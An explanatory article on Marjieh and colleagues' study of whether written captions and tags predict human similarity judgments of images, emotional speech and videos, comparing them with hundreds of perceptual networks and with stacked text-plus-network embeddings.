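# "Words are all you need?" by Raja Marjieh and colleagues: language as a stand-in for human similarity judgments

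## The cost of measuring similarity, and the first attempts to predict it (to early 2022)

Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022), in *Words are all you need?*, asked whether written descriptions of images, sounds and videos can predict people's similarity judgments. They compared the descriptions with 611 pre-trained neural networks that take the image, sound or video itself as input. Descriptions did about as well as the networks, and combining the two worked best.

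Marjieh and colleagues presented "Words are all you need?" in 2023 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but the problem it addresses comes from psychology. Psychologists have long relied on people's ratings of how alike two things are, and the cost of collecting these ratings rises steeply with the number of items.

### Similarity judgments and similarity matrices

Psychologists can't directly observe how a person represents a tiger or a chair, so they use similarity judgments as indirect evidence. A similarity judgment is a person's rating of how alike two items are, or a choice that implies such a rating. People who find two things alike tend to extend what they know about one to the other, which is why many psychological models of categorisation and inference start from similarity. Psychologists also use the ratings for multidimensional scaling, a procedure that places items on a map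 so that those people find similar lie close together. These maps are often easy to interpret. For example, on maps of animals and vegetables, Marjieh and colleagues could identify a group of predators and distinguish vegetables that grow above ground from those that grow below it.

Researchers build such a map from a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each item, whose cells hold the average rating for each pair. A neural network can be used to produce a table of the same shape. The network represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the closeness of two embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

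In an example with invented numbers, people rate the similarity of three pairs on a scale from 0 to 10, giving tiger and leopard 9, tiger and chair 1, and leopard and chair 2. A model has the embeddings (4, 3) for the tiger, (3, 4) for the leopard and (−3, 4) for the chair, each of length 5. The dot product for tiger and leopard is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine similarity is 0 for tiger and chair and 0.28 for leopard and chair. The Pearson correlation r, which measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relation, is about 0.99 between (9, 1, 2) and (0.96, 0, 0.28). The difference in scale between the two lists does not affect r. Real studies use thousands of pairs, because three are too few to give a reliable correlation.

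A person and a network have no parts in common, so comparing them directly would require a rule for matching the parts of one to the parts of the other. Correlating two tables of pairwise (dis)similarities makes the rule unnecessary because both tables refer to the same items, as *Representational geometry*, a review of the method's use in neuroscience, points out.

The correlation is one measure of representational alignment, which Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. In AI research, "alignment" also commonly refers to building systems that share human values. Knowing that a network groups animals exactly as people do would not tell us its goals. In the 2023 preprint of the same survey, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues treat value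 alignment separately and leave open whether progress on representations would help with it.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Each of N items pairs with N − 1 others, but N(N − 1) counts every pair twice (tiger with chair, chair with tiger), so there are N(N − 1)/2 distinct pairs. For 100 items, that is 4,950 pairs. For 50,000 images, a modest number in machine learning, it is about 1.25 billion, and each pair needs several ratings for a stable average.

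Classical methods other than rating every pair require on the order of N log N to N cubed judgments for N items, according to a footnote in the 2023 paper. A task where people pick the odd one out of three items is at the upper end, since 100 items form 161,700 different triplets.

The number of descriptions grows only in proportion to N. Fifteen descriptions for each of 50,000 images come to 750,000 texts. Writing a description takes longer than rating a pair, but so many fewer descriptions are needed that this hardly matters. In a study described below, workers earned two cents for rating four pairs. At that price, ten ratings for every pair among 50,000 images would cost about $62 million.

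### How good could a prediction be?

Human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not match them exactly. Researchers therefore estimate a reliability ceiling. They split the ratings for each pair into two random halves, average each half into its own similarity matrix, and correlate the two matrices. This correlation understates the reliability of the full data, since each half contains only half the ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the full data's reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.60, the estimate is 0.75.

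Marjieh and colleagues use this number as an approximate upper bound on prediction. It is approximate because the formula assumes that the two halves are equally noisy, and because the estimate varies with the sample of raters. A more basic problem is that reliability is the proper upper bound for R-squared, the share of variance explained, rather than for r. Classical test theory, the branch of statistics behind the formula, treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. On that assumption, a model that predicted the true scores exactly would correlate with the observed ones at the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.87 for a reliability of 0.75. A model's r can therefore exceed the reliability without anything having gone wrong, although for a simple correlation the square of r, which equals R-squared, should not.

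Nor does the ceiling mark a limit on human agreement as such. More ratings per pair would raise it.

### Predicting similarity from images

A neural network's own similarity matrix might replace expensive human ratings. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths tested this on photographs in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017; published in *Cognitive Science* in 2018). They assembled six sets of 120 images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set called "various". More than 1,200 online workers rated the similarity of pairs within each set from 0 to 10. Each set had 7,140 pairs and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings.

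The networks were convolutional image classifiers, which pass a picture through successive layers of learned filters. All had learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. Peterson and colleagues used the activations in each network's last hidden layer as the embedding and measured similarity by the dot product. VGG, a network with 4,096 numbers per image, did best on all six sets. Its similarities explained 58% of the variance in ratings of animals but only 19% for furniture. The human ratings of animals also formed tight clusters and a sensible hierarchy, but the network's similarities showed neither.

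Peterson and colleagues then tried reweighting. The unadjusted method gives every dimension of the embedding an equal say, although a feature that helps to tell a thousand categories apart may be irrelevant to comparing two fruits. Reweighting gives each dimension k its own weight w, so that the predicted similarity of items i and j becomes

s(i, j) = Σ w(k) · f(i, k) · f(j, k),

where f(i, k) is the value of dimension k for item i. Finding the weights is a linear regression on human ratings. With thousands of weights and only 7,140 pairs, an ordinary regression would fit noise, so they used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. As a check they scrambled the predictors and ran the whole procedure again; it never explained more than 1% of the variance.

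The table gives R-squared for VGG on each set. In the third column, images in the test pairs could also appear in the pairs used for fitting, but in the fourth they could not.

| Image set | Unadjusted | Reweighted, shared images | Reweighted, new images | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
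| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The fourth column matters most for anyone who wants to avoid collecting ratings, because they need to predict similarity for images that nobody has rated. The average there is 0.49, compared with 0.68 with shared images and 0.37 with no fitting. The third column appears to show near-complete success, with results slightly above the human reliability for furniture and "various", but it doesn't show how well the predictions work for unrated images.

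Weights fitted to one set also worked poorly on others. Those fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variance for animals, compared with 58% for VGG without fitted weights, and those fitted to animals explained 2% for furniture. Training on five sets and testing on the sixth reportedly gave scores between 0.53 and 0.63. These scores are hard to reconcile with the other results, because the 0.63 for fruits is higher than both the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits themselves and the reliability of the fruit ratings.

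A second experiment gave better evidence that reweighting captured something real. In it, 2,880 people learned to sort new images into groups, and they learned groups based on reweighted VGG similarities more easily than groups based on unadjusted ones.

### Predicting similarity from words

A vision network works only on images, and it may miss what people know about an object beyond how it looks. In February 2022, *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues) replaced the network's representation of each image with text. It reused the six image sets and their ratings to compare text with VGG directly.

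The team tried two kinds of text, a short label for each image, such as "red onion", and free descriptions. Labels already existed for five of the image sets, and the team wrote those for the animals. For the descriptions, the study recruited 328 people in the United States, paid them $12 an hour and screened them with an English vocabulary test. Each person wrote up to 30 descriptions of at least five words, covering only the important parts of the image. Each image received about 15 descriptions, for a total of roughly 10,000, compared with 428,400 ratings.

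The simplest way to use labels is to check whether two images share one. This yes-or-no measure explained 31% of the variance on average, and 69% for automobiles, where it outperformed the unadjusted vision network. But it cannot reflect that a tiger is closer to a leopard than to a goat. To capture such differences, the team used ConceptNet Numberbatch, a word-embedding model trained on a graph of commonsense relations between concepts. For the descriptions they used BERT, a widely used language model, and averaged its embeddings over all the words of a description and then over all the descriptions of an image. They compared images by cosine similarity, then applied the same reweighting as Peterson and colleagues and tested it on images not used in the fit.

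| Source of the embedding | Numbers per image | Average R-squared, unadjusted | Average R-squared, reweighted, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (Numberbatch) | 300 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Descriptions (BERT) | 768 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Labels and descriptions joined | 1,068 | not reported | 0.66 |
| Images (VGG) | 4,096 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Marjieh and colleagues concluded that their text models outperformed the earlier visual approach, but the table supports this only after fitting to human judgments. Without fitting, the vision network was slightly ahead of the labels and well ahead of the descriptions. Fitting also required many ratings. Holding out one of six equal parts of the 120 images leaves 100 for training, which form 4,950 pairs that people had already rated ten times each. The result shows that text embeddings contain the information needed to predict similarity, but not that a researcher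 could collect descriptions, skip the ratings and do better than with a vision network.

The labels also accounted for most of the success. Descriptions alone scored slightly below the vision network even after reweighting, although the team had used the best-performing BERT layer in each case. Adding descriptions to the labels raised the average from 0.63 to 0.66, with the largest gain for vegetables (0.43 to 0.54). The team suspected that averaging many descriptions blurred the different aspects of an image that each had captured. The best single source was one tidy label per image, which most new collections lack.

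In its category-level results, the study reprints Peterson and colleagues' scores for VGG but puts the figures for vegetables, furniture and "various" under the wrong headings in the unadjusted and training-set rows. The averages and the row for new images are unaffected.

The researchers also looked at pairs for which the visual and label-based predictions differed most. People seemed to go by appearance when the objects were unfamiliar and to ignore it when they knew what they were looking at. The researchers offered this as a hypothesis, based on a handful of examples. They also proposed trying the method on sound and video, as the 2023 paper later did.

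The scores in the two papers can't be compared directly, because the February 2022 study reports R-squared and the 2023 paper reports r. An R-squared of 0.49 corresponds to an r of 0.70, and an r of 0.66 in the later paper corresponds to an R-squared of 0.44. The later paper also kept only three of the six image sets (animals, furniture and vegetables), and it left reweighting out of its main analysis because Marjieh and colleagues now considered the method unstable and prone to overfitting. Its main scores therefore correspond to the unadjusted column above, where text had scored lower.

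## How the study collected descriptions and turned them into predictions (2022)

Without reweighting, a text-based prediction depends entirely on the descriptions and the model that embeds them. For the 2023 paper, Marjieh and colleagues devised a new way of collecting tags, which are words or very short phrases that each name one feature of an item. They also found a language model that embeds captions (free-text descriptions) better than plain BERT.

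### The five datasets

Three of the datasets are Peterson and colleagues' sets of animals, furniture and vegetables, with 120 photographs each. The similarity ratings came with these datasets and the captions came from the February 2022 study, so only the tags were new.

The fourth is emotional speech from RAVDESS. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, recorded 24 professional actors from the Toronto area, whom the 2023 paper calls American. Each actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight ways: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. The words carry no emotion, so listeners can judge it only from the voice. Marjieh and colleagues used 1,000 of these recordings. They say they chose three emotions per speaker and sentence, but the total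 is correct only if they chose three recordings of each of the seven non-neutral emotions. That makes 24 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 1,008 recordings, from which they dropped 104 at random before adding all 96 neutral ones.

The fifth dataset consists of 1,000 videos from Mini-Kinetics-200, which *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017) introduced as a smaller version of a large YouTube collection. The clips last about ten seconds and show 200 human activities, such as swimming or playing the accordion. The team drew five clips of each activity from the validation set.

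People described all 1,000 recordings and all 1,000 videos but rated the similarity of only 100 of each. The team balanced the 100 recordings by emotion and drew the 100 videos at random. A random draw of 100 videos covers about 80 of the 200 activities and includes only about 20 pairs showing the same activity, so nearly all the video ratings compare different activities.

The three image datasets have 7,140 rated pairs each, and the speech and video datasets have 4,950 each, for a total of 31,320. About two thirds of these are the older image pairs.

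| Dataset | Items described | Items rated in pairs | People rating pairs | People writing captions | People tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 120 | 120 | earlier study | earlier study | 56 |
| Furniture | 120 | 120 | earlier study | earlier study | 58 |
| Vegetables | 120 | 120 | earlier study | earlier study | 57 |
| Emotional speech | 1,000 | 100 | 252 | 151 | 217 |
| Activity videos | 1,000 | 100 | 284 | 196 | 221 |

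The new experiments had 1,492 participants and produced 206,339 human judgments, all of which the team released. Marjieh and colleagues counted 1,823 participants in their first preprint because they included 331 people from an experiment on voice similarity.

### Participants and instructions

All the participants were adults in the United States who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had completed more than 5,000 earlier tasks with a 99% approval rate, and they earned $9 to $12 an hour. Participants who would write captions or tags first took a vocabulary test. They saw twelve strings of letters, such as "unkempt" and "kilp", for one second each and had to say which were English words. They needed at least eight correct answers to pass, which someone guessing at random would get about one time in five. In the speech and video experiments,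 everyone also had to pick the quietest of three tones correctly in at least four of six trials. This is hard without headphones because the sound waves partly cancel.

Each rater then judged up to 85 pairs on a scale from 0 ("completely dissimilar") to 6 ("completely similar"). Five of the pairs were repeats, and raters who answered them consistently earned a bonus of up to ten cents. Marjieh and colleagues report about five ratings per pair, but the participant numbers imply about 4.3 for speech and 4.9 for video, compared with exactly ten for the images. Having fewer ratings per pair by itself lowers the reliability ceiling for speech and video.

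The speech raters judged how similar the speakers' emotions were, and the video raters judged how similar the activities were. The aspect being compared is called the respect of similarity. Captioners and taggers were likewise told to describe the emotions in a recording or the activities in a video. This gives the text an advantage over a perceptual model, a network that takes the sound or video itself as input. A caption that follows the instructions leaves out details such as the speaker's sex or the colour of the swimming pool, while the network is given no information about which details matter. A researcher who knows the relevant respect in advance can fairly use this advantage, but when captions beat a network on emotional speech, the instructions are part of the reason.

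The team reused the caption rules of the February 2022 study, which also required at least four different words and banned openings such as "There is". Each participant described up to 50 items, and the program ended the session early if their captions were nearly identical to one another. The team aimed for about ten captions per item. Even if everyone had described 50 items, the 151 people who captioned recordings could have supplied only about 7.5 captions per recording, while the 196 who captioned videos could have supplied close to ten per video.

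### How STEP-Tag works

Machine learning researchers routinely ask people for captions, but there was no agreed way to collect tags without giving people a fixed list. Marjieh and colleagues proposed the Sequential Transmission Evaluation Pipeline, called STEP-Tag when used for tagging. They adapted it from transmission-chain experiments in psychology, where one participant's output becomes the next participant's input. Each item has its own chain, with one participant per round.

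1. The first participant sees or hears the item and types at least one tag.
2. The next participant gives each existing tag one to five stars for relevance, or flags it as irrelevant. In a screenshot of the video task, for example, "picking" has five stars and "apple" has a flag.
3. The same participant can then add missing tags. A tag of three or more words brings up a message asking whether the spaces are necessary.
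4. The revised list goes to the next participant. A tag drops out once more than two people have flagged it.
5. From the tenth round on, the program checks whether the chain is full, which requires at least two tags with three or more ratings each and an average of three stars. A chain that never fills up stops after 20 rounds.

Each batch ran for less than a day, and 11 of the 360 image chains ran out of time before finishing.

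Participants earned an extra cent for each new tag that others accepted. The study warned them after one flagged tag and excluded them after two. These rules discourage careless tags, but they don't reward tags that distinguish one item from another. For a video of someone playing the accordion, a participant would earn as much for "person" as for "accordion".

To check whether the procedure was worth the trouble, the team predicted the video ratings from four kinds of text.

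| Text used for each video | Correlation with human ratings (r) |
|---|---|
| Tags from the final round | 0.74 |
| The dataset's own activity label | 0.64 |
| Tags from the first round | 0.44 |
| One highly rated tag, picked at random | 0.35 |

Marjieh and colleagues call this check small and exploratory, and they treat the first-round tags as equivalent to tagging without a chain. But those tags come from one person per video, whereas the final tags draw on ten or more. The rise from 0.44 to 0.74 could come from having more people, even if they never saw or rated one another's tags. Testing the chain itself would require pooling tags from ten people who tagged each video independently. The comparison with the activity labels is more useful in practice, because it suggests that a dataset with good labels already has most of what the tags provide, without further data collection.

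### From text to a similarity score

For captions, the team again averaged the embeddings of an item's descriptions and compared items by cosine similarity. They tried BERT, the later model DeBERTa, and two models trained with SimCSE. SimCSE training pulls together the embeddings of sentence pairs in which one sentence implies the other, and pushes apart those of unrelated sentences. The cosine similarity of two sentences therefore reflects how close they are in meaning, even without weights fitted to human ratings.

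Of the four candidate models, the larger SimCSE model agreed best with people, although DeBERTa ranked first on a published list of models by their agreement with human evaluations of text. The team chose the model using the same judgments they wanted to predict, which slightly inflates its measured agreement, though the effect should be small with four candidates. They also tried joining an item's captions into one paragraph before embedding it, which often made the predictions worse.

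The team ran two other experiments with language models, on the images only. In one, they prompted GPT-3, a large text-generating model, to state the similarity directly. In the other, captioning software wrote the descriptions instead of people, but the resulting predictions were poor.

The main method for tags looks up each tag in ConceptNet Numberbatch, the word-embedding model that the earlier study used for labels. It corrects the spelling of unknown tags and splits phrases missing from the dictionary into single words. It then averages the embeddings of an item's tags and compares items by cosine similarity, as with captions.

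An alternative counts shared tags but treats two tags as the same when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7. Suppose one image has the tags {cat, kitten, lawn, ball}, another has {cat, lawn, tree, sun}, and "cat" and "kitten" are the only different words similar enough to count as the same tag. Three of the first image's tags have a match in the second, and two of the second image's tags have a match in the first. The number of shared tags is the smaller of these counts, 2. The number of distinct tags is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5, so the similarity is 2/5.

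The remaining methods need no embeddings. They work from the words alone, which could make them useful for languages that have no good language model. The simplest is co-occurrence, which compares every word describing item i with every word describing item j and computes the share of these comparisons that match:

S(i, j) = Σ δ(w(i, k), w(j, l)) / (n(i) · n(j)).

Here w(i, k) is the k-th word for item i, n(i) is the number of words for that item, and δ is 1 when two words are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all k and l. The lists {dog, brown, running} and {dog, brown, sleeping, pet} give 3 × 4 = 12 comparisons, of which two match, so the similarity is 2/12, or about 0.17. Oddly, two identical lists of three different words score only 3/9, and longer identical lists score even less.

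For tags, the program repeats each word once for every star it received across all rounds, so agreement on a prominent feature counts for more than agreement on a minor one. Suppose that "dog" has five stars in both lists, "brown" has two in the first and one in the second, and other words that don't match bring each list to ten entries. The lists then have 5 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 27 matches among 100 comparisons, and the similarity rises to 0.27.

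Co-occurrence counts a match on "person" as much as a match on "accordion". Tf-idf corrects for this by multiplying each word's count by a factor that is smaller for words that appear in more items, before computing cosine similarity. The team also tried bm25, a related formula from search engines that adjusts for text length, and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap between texts. None of these methods captures the relation between "puppy" and "dog". For tf-idf and bm25, the team also used software that removes common words and reduces the others to their dictionary forms. Such software exists for English but may not exist for languages that lack a good language model.

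### Joining text and perception

The team's hybrid method joins two embeddings of each item end to end, one from a perceptual model and one of the item's description. If the first has 1,000 numbers and the second has 500, the resulting "stacked embedding" has 1,500. The predicted similarity between two items is again the cosine similarity between their embeddings.

The two parts come from unrelated models, so one may have much larger numbers than the other and would then dominate. In the first preprint, Marjieh and colleagues standardised every dimension to the same mean and spread. After that step, a part with twice as many dimensions still has about twice the influence. For the final paper, they multiplied the text embedding by a single adjustable number, s.

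The effect of s is easiest to see when both parts have length 1. Let c_model be the cosine similarity of two items according to the perceptual model and c_text their similarity according to the text. The dot product of the two stacked embeddings is c_model + s² c_text, and each has length √(1 + s²). Their cosine similarity is therefore

(c_model + s² c_text) / (1 + s²).

This is a weighted average of the two predictions. With c_model = 0.3 and c_text = 0.8, setting s to 1 gives the midpoint, 0.55. Setting s to 2 gives the text four times the weight of the perceptual model, for a result of (0.3 + 3.2)/5 = 0.70. If the parts have other lengths, the weights also depend on those lengths and can differ between pairs of items.

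A researcher can set s by hand, but Marjieh and colleagues tuned it on human ratings of the 190 pairs among 20 items, or about 950 ratings at five per pair. Fitting one number to 190 pairs carries little risk of overfitting, unlike fitting the hundreds or thousands of weights used in reweighting. But the stacks also used the perceptual models that had agreed best with people, and a researcher starting on a new kind of material would need some ratings to identify those models.

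The study probably built a separate stack of embeddings for each of the five best perceptual models, joining each model's embeddings with the best text embedding. The final paper describes joining them "into a single set of long embeddings", which could also mean one stack containing all five models. In the first preprint, though, each stack pairs one perceptual model with the SimCSE captions. The final paper also shows averages and standard deviations for each type of method, which fits several stacks better than one.

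### The cost for 1,000 clips

A set of 1,000 clips has 499,500 pairs. Five ratings per pair would require about 2.5 million ratings, compared with about 10,000 captions at ten per clip. At those rates, the ratio of ratings to captions is (N − 1)/4 for N clips, or about 25 for 100 clips and 250 for 1,000.

Neither captions nor tags were consistently quicker to collect. Participants spent 187 seconds on captions and 230 on tags for each speech recording, and 291 seconds on captions and 264 on tags for each video. These figures must be totals over everyone who described the item, because 50 captions at 187 seconds each would take more than two and a half hours, and every session lasted less than 30 minutes.

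Captions for 1,000 videos would take about 81 hours and cost at most about $970 in wages. Rating a pair means watching two clips of about ten seconds each, so 2.5 million ratings would take nearly 14,000 hours and cost at least $125,000.

The team used the descriptions to predict full similarity matrices for the 1,000 recordings and the 1,000 videos, and released both matrices. Only 4,950 of the 499,500 pairs in each matrix, about 1%, have human ratings to check the predictions against.

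## What the comparison with 611 models found (2022 to 2023)

For images, speech and video, stacked embeddings agreed best with the human ratings, followed by text alone and then perceptual models alone. None reached the reliability ceiling. Among the text methods, captions worked best for speech and tags for video.

Of the 611 models, Marjieh and colleagues tested 569 on images, 36 on speech and 6 on video. They give exact figures for the networks but report most of the text scores only as bars in a chart.

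| Material | Networks tested | Best network (r) | Average network (r) | Best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 569 | Swin, 0.66 | not printed | captions, about level with Swin |
| Emotional speech | 36 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.51 | 0.36 | captions |
| Activity videos | 6 | SlowFast, 0.65 | 0.57 | tags, 0.74 |

Text had its clearest success with video. Based on the squared correlations, tags account for about 55% of the variance in the ratings and SlowFast for 42%, even though SlowFast had been trained to classify clips from Kinetics-400, the larger collection from which Mini-Kinetics-200 was drawn. Similarities computed from the videos' audio had almost no correlation with the ratings.

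The speech networks did worst, even those with relevant training. Several of the 36 were specialised in recognising emotions, and they scored between 0.11 and 0.49. Four of these scored exactly the same as their counterparts specialised in identifying speakers. The specialised training probably didn't change the layers that the team compared, so the 36 probably include some duplicates.

For images, the best vision network, Swin, scored about 0.19 below the limit on r, which is the square root of the reliability of the human judgments. Peterson and colleagues' reliability figures for animals, furniture and vegetables average about 0.72, and their square roots average about 0.85. Swin's score was only 0.06 below the average reliability, so comparing it with that figure makes the network look closer to the limit than it was.

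### Did text beat the networks?

Marjieh and colleagues described the value of text differently in the two versions of the paper. In the June 2022 preprint, subtitled "Capturing human sensory similarity with textual descriptors", they asked how far language can capture sensory experience and described captions as "on par with the best pure-vision model". In the 2023 abstract, they presented text as a cheaper substitute for human ratings, with results that "still improve performance over the DNN-based methods" (DNNs, or deep neural networks, are the perceptual models).

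Swin's score rose only from 0.65 to 0.66 between the versions, so the networks had not become worse. The two statements can both be true because one is about the best network and the other is about networks as a group. The image networks date from 2014 to 2022 and include many weak ones, which lower the group average. A researcher would not pick a network at random, so the preprint's conclusion is fairer for photographs of common objects.

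On the other hand, comparing text with the best of 569 networks is a little unfair to text. The highest of so many scores is partly due to luck, and a researcher with no human ratings would not know to choose Swin. Model size and accuracy on ImageNet were not reliable guides either. Across the image models, agreement with people correlated at 0.39 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and at 0.26 with ImageNet accuracy, so size accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores and accuracy for about 7%.

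The preprint's figures for individual networks show that size and ImageNet accuracy are often poor guides to how well a network matches human similarity judgments. A version of Swin with 23 million parameters scored 0.65, while a ResNeXt network with 826 million scored 0.53 despite being more accurate on ImageNet (85% against 82%). VGG-11, an old design with an accuracy of only 70%, scored 0.57. BEiT, an image transformer, did very well on ImageNet but poorly on human similarity. Newer networks also tend to be larger, so even the weak correlation with size may partly reflect other improvements in design and training.

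### What the stacks gained

Marjieh and colleagues infer from the success of the stacks that vision and language capture partly different sources of variation in human judgments. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two predictions that have the same spread. If they correlate with the human ratings at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at ρ, their average correlates with the ratings at

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

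Suppose that both predictions score 0.65. Averaging them raises the score only to 0.67 if they correlate with each other at 0.9, but to 0.73 if they correlate at 0.6. A large gain therefore means that the two predictions make different errors.

However, the errors may differ for reasons other than language. Two vision networks with different designs also make different errors, so averaging their predictions could help too. Comparing the gain from combining two such networks with the gain from combining words and a vision network would show how much of the improvement is due to language.

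The stacks also ranked first partly because of how the team built them. The team chose the best-scoring parts and then tested the stacks on the same datasets, which inflates the stacks' absolute scores. Comparing a stack with its own parts is fairer, because the parts benefit from the same selection. The adjustable weight s can also make a stack rely almost entirely on the network or on the text, so a stack with a well-chosen s can hardly do worse than the better of the two. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the ranking.

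The team also tested CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions and places both in one shared space. CLIP can embed both an image and its descriptions, so the two embeddings can be stacked without a second model. In the preprint, one version of CLIP scored 0.50 from the images, 0.55 from the captions and 0.59 from the two stacked. Stacks made from separately trained vision and language models scored higher. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from combining two good sources of information and does not require training them together. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, though, because CLIP's image embedding was much weaker than Swin's.

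### Cheaper shortcuts

Collecting descriptions still takes people and money, so the team tried to reduce the human work further. They gave GPT-3 the tags for two images, but not the images themselves, and asked it how similar the images were. Its answers correlated with human ratings at 0.62, close to Swin's 0.66. People had written the tags, however, so GPT-3 replaced only the step from text to a similarity score. Captions from image-captioning software did much worse, with a correlation of 0.29.

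In the preprint, simple word counts (tf-idf) applied to the image captions did surprisingly well, coming just behind Swin. Each image had about 15 captions, so each obvious word probably appeared in at least one of them, which reduces the need for a model that recognises synonyms.

Reweighting often helped captions but did not consistently help the networks. On the images, it narrowed the gap to the reliability ceiling without closing it. In the video data, some reweighted captions exceeded the ceiling, which the preprint attributed partly to overfitting. The preprint nevertheless called the results consistent with the main analysis.

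### Choosing a method

The final paper includes a short guide to help researchers choose a method for obtaining similarity data, based on how many items they have and which models exist for their material. Rating every pair is practical for a small set, as 30 items form only 435 pairs. For larger sets, the results favour stacking when a researcher has both a suitable network and descriptions.

Some materials have no suitable network, and Marjieh and colleagues give medical images and languages with few digital resources as examples. Descriptions alone are then the obvious substitute, with word counts as a fallback if there is no language model either. But the study did not test text on such materials. Its photographs, emotional voices and everyday activities are all things ordinary people can name. Medical scans may differ in ways that only a radiologist could describe, and a radiologist's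 time would cost far more than an online worker's.

It is less clear whether captions or tags work better. Captions did better on one set of recordings and tags did better on one set of videos, but the two sets differ in too many ways to support a general rule.

The final paper lists its reliance on American participants writing in English as a limitation. The study shows that Americans' descriptions predict Americans' ratings, and using those descriptions as a stand-in for the judgments of people elsewhere requires a further assumption. The preprint suggested using the method to compare cultures, which would require collecting descriptions and ratings in each. It also warned that similarity data can carry human biases, such as racial and gender biases, into models trained on it.

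### The same recordings, judged for emotion and for voice

The preprint included an experiment that the team left out of the final version. Besides the people who rated the 100 speech recordings for emotion, another 257 heard pairs of the same recordings and judged how similar the speakers' voices were, regardless of emotion.

The two groups produced very different similarity matrices, with a correlation of only 0.33. On a map of the emotion ratings, the recordings spread out by how pleasant and how intense the emotion was, while on a map of the voice ratings they formed two clusters, one of men and one of women. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation somewhat, but judging from the maps, the instructions almost certainly changed what people compared.

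Two recordings therefore have no single "human similarity" for a model to match. People need to know in what respect to compare them, and any method that predicts their judgments must take this into account. Researchers can do so with text by asking for different descriptions. The team had 39 people write captions about the voices and 35 people tag them, and predictions from the voice captions reached the reliability ceiling. A network used in the standard way produces the same similarity matrix for both questions.

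This handicap doesn't fully explain the networks' poor results. If two matrices correlate at 0.33, a third can correlate with both at up to √((1 + 0.33)/2), or about 0.82. The version of wav2vec 2.0 that did best on emotion scored 0.51 on emotion and 0.40 on voices, far below what a single matrix could achieve. Either the networks were missing information about both emotions and voices, or their cosine similarities didn't reflect it.

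Dropping the experiment made the final paper simpler, with one kind of judgment for each dataset. It also removed the best evidence that text has an advantage that doesn't depend on outperforming the latest network. In every remaining experiment with speech and video, the instructions directed raters and caption writers to the same aspect, so the paper doesn't show how much the scores depend on that match. Using captions about emotion to predict the voice ratings, and captions about the voice to predict the emotion ratings, would have measured this directly.

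Later work tried to give the instruction to the network itself. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million votes on sets of three images. For each set, annotators picked the image that differed most in a named aspect, such as colour, pose or background. Text-to-image models generated the images, and language and vision-language models (which take both images and text as input) proposed the aspects. Annotators could answer "can't tell", and the researchers dropped an aspect when at least three of five gave that answer.

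The researchers scored each model by how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with its choice. Guessing gives 33.3%. DreamSim, a measure of overall similarity that cannot take an instruction, scored 50.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing models at 58.4%, while two randomly drawn human votes agreed 67.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model on the new votes, which reduced the gap to the human figure from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. On a second test, which used the outputs of 17 image-processing and image-generation algorithms, the gap fell from 15.8 points to 10.0.

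A model can score above the human figure in this study. If five annotators split three to one to one, two random votes agree 44% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice agrees with 60% of the votes. The fine-tuned model could therefore improve by more than 2.8 points. The model also had trouble separating one aspect from another. When asked to compare only the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

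Wang and colleagues collected judgments directly because they thought captions do not reliably include the fine differences people notice when they compare images. Someone who captions one picture at a time has no reason to mention that its light is slightly warmer than the next picture's. This limits the text method, and asking writers to describe the lighting would only partly help, since they still could not see the other picture.

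### Similar matrices, different features

A high correlation with human ratings does not show that a model uses the same features as people. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, examined this problem for comparisons between networks and brains, which also correlate two matrices. In their everyday example, one system compares objects only by shininess and another only by shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both. On a set of such objects, the two systems would produce similar matrices even though they use different features.

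They then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one copy of VGG-16 to classify ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel whose position gave away the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that were similar in the ordinary network. When they tested both networks on images with the added pixel, the matrices matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. The match was much weaker when the pixel positions were unrelated to those similarities. Adding a small patch in a similar way made a network match recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did.

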